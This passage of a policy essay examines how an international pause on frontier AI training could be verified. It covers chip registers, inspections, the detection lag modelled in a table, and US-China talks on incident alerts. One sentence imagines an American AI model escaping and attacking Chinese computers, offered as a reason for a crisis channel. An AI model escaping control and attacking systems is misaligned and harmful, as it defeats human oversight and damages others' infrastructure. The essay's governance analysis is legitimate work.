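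| Satellite images and power supply | Large data centres | Clusters on existing industrial sites |
| Chip register and location checks | Missing or moved chips | Chips that never entered the register |
| Visits to declared sites | Extra chips and tampering | Undeclared sites |
| Records of the work | Forbidden training on declared chips | Training elsewhere |
| Reports from staff | Secret projects | Projects whose staff stay silent |

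It is also hard to tell training apart from ordinary use. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. These swings can damage the electricity grid, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, proposes ways to smooth them. Smoothing them would also remove a useful sign of training. Reinforcement learning looks even more like ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

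The devices also have to satisfy two governments that don't trust each other. China would suspect American chips of spying, and American companies would fear that their model weights could be stolen. Arms-control researchers faced the same problem with instruments for inspecting nuclear warheads. One of their solutions is to build many identical devices and let each side choose some at random to take away and dismantle. That could work for a monitor attached to a data cable, but it is less convincing for a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

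### Small runs and better methods

DeepSeek developed its reasoning model R1 on modest clusters. Building the base model took 2,048 chips and about $5.6 million. Turning it into R1 took 512 chips and cost about $294,000, the company reported in *Nature* in 2025. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would have missed both stages. Companies can also spread training across several sites, as Prime Intellect, an American start-up, did with a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025.

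Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. The largest undeclared cluster, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, would need about five years to reach the training limit. But the rule would bring thousands of universities and small companies under inspection.

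Even a strict limit on calculations becomes looser as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years into an agreement, a permitted run could match one that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

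In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past improvement in algorithms came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. This is somewhat reassuring, because a limit on the size of training runs might also slow the discovery and use of better methods. But the evidence comes from years when people did nearly all the research, and AI systems that test ideas by themselves could find different methods.

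### An illustration of detection lag

How quickly inspectors must find a violation depends on how far ahead the honest side was and how fast the cheat can work in secret. Suppose that both countries stop training while the United States is L months ahead, and that China then cheats. Its hidden work produces v months of normal progress each month. Inspectors discover it after k months, and American companies need another r months to restart, during which China works openly at normal speed. China has then gained vk + r months and overtakes the United States if

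k > (L − r) / v.

The table uses an r of one month and the two estimates of the gap given earlier. The speeds are invented for the illustration.

| Speed of the hidden work | Longest safe lag with a 3-month lead | Longest safe lag with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 8 months | 24 months |
| Half of normal | 4 months | 12 months |
| Normal | 2 months | 6 months |
| Twice normal | 1 month | 3 months |

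With a seven-month lead, the United States could tolerate undetected work at a quarter of normal speed for almost all of Amodei's "year or two". But a country whose AI did most of the research might cheat at normal speed or faster, even with few chips, and if the lead was short, inspectors would have only a month or two to catch it. By comparison, companies in 2012 typically took about eight months to notice hackers in their own networks.

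China starts behind, so it has no such margin. Any American cheating would widen the gap, so Beijing would need to detect violations faster than Washington would, and it would need at least as much access to American data centres as it gave the United States to Chinese ones. Both countries could make a violation less rewarding by keeping their chips and teams ready to restart quickly, which would lower r, but they would have to do this without breaking the pause.

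### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could build these tools before deciding whether to use them to slow down.

That makes it hard to use the reciprocity argument against the letter. If China might cheat, the United States has more reason to develop good inspections. Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and found evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they were less sure of other parts of the case. Research on chip registers and tamper-proof monitors would also help Washington enforce its export controls, so it would be worth paying for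 even if China never signed an agreement.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to set up the alert channel and hold another dialogue in November.

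The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text referred to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). More importantly, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

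A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation could help, as it did at Anzio in 1944, when the Allied commander told the Germans that a release of gas was an accident. But a channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

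On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests would be a modest start on verification, because two governments can't check a limit on dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure those abilities. The governments would need to be careful about what they shared, since someone could learn how to build a biological weapon from a detailed test of whether a model can help build one.

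Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation with AI unless a human was involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua reported only Xi's more general remark about human control. Either version would be easy to accept but almost impossible to check, for the same reasons that limits on autonomous weapons are.

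Three days before that meeting, the American Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new restrictions will test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If they ever discuss a register of AI chips, it would have to include the chips that Washington has been trying to keep out of China, and Chinese companies would have to admit to owning them.
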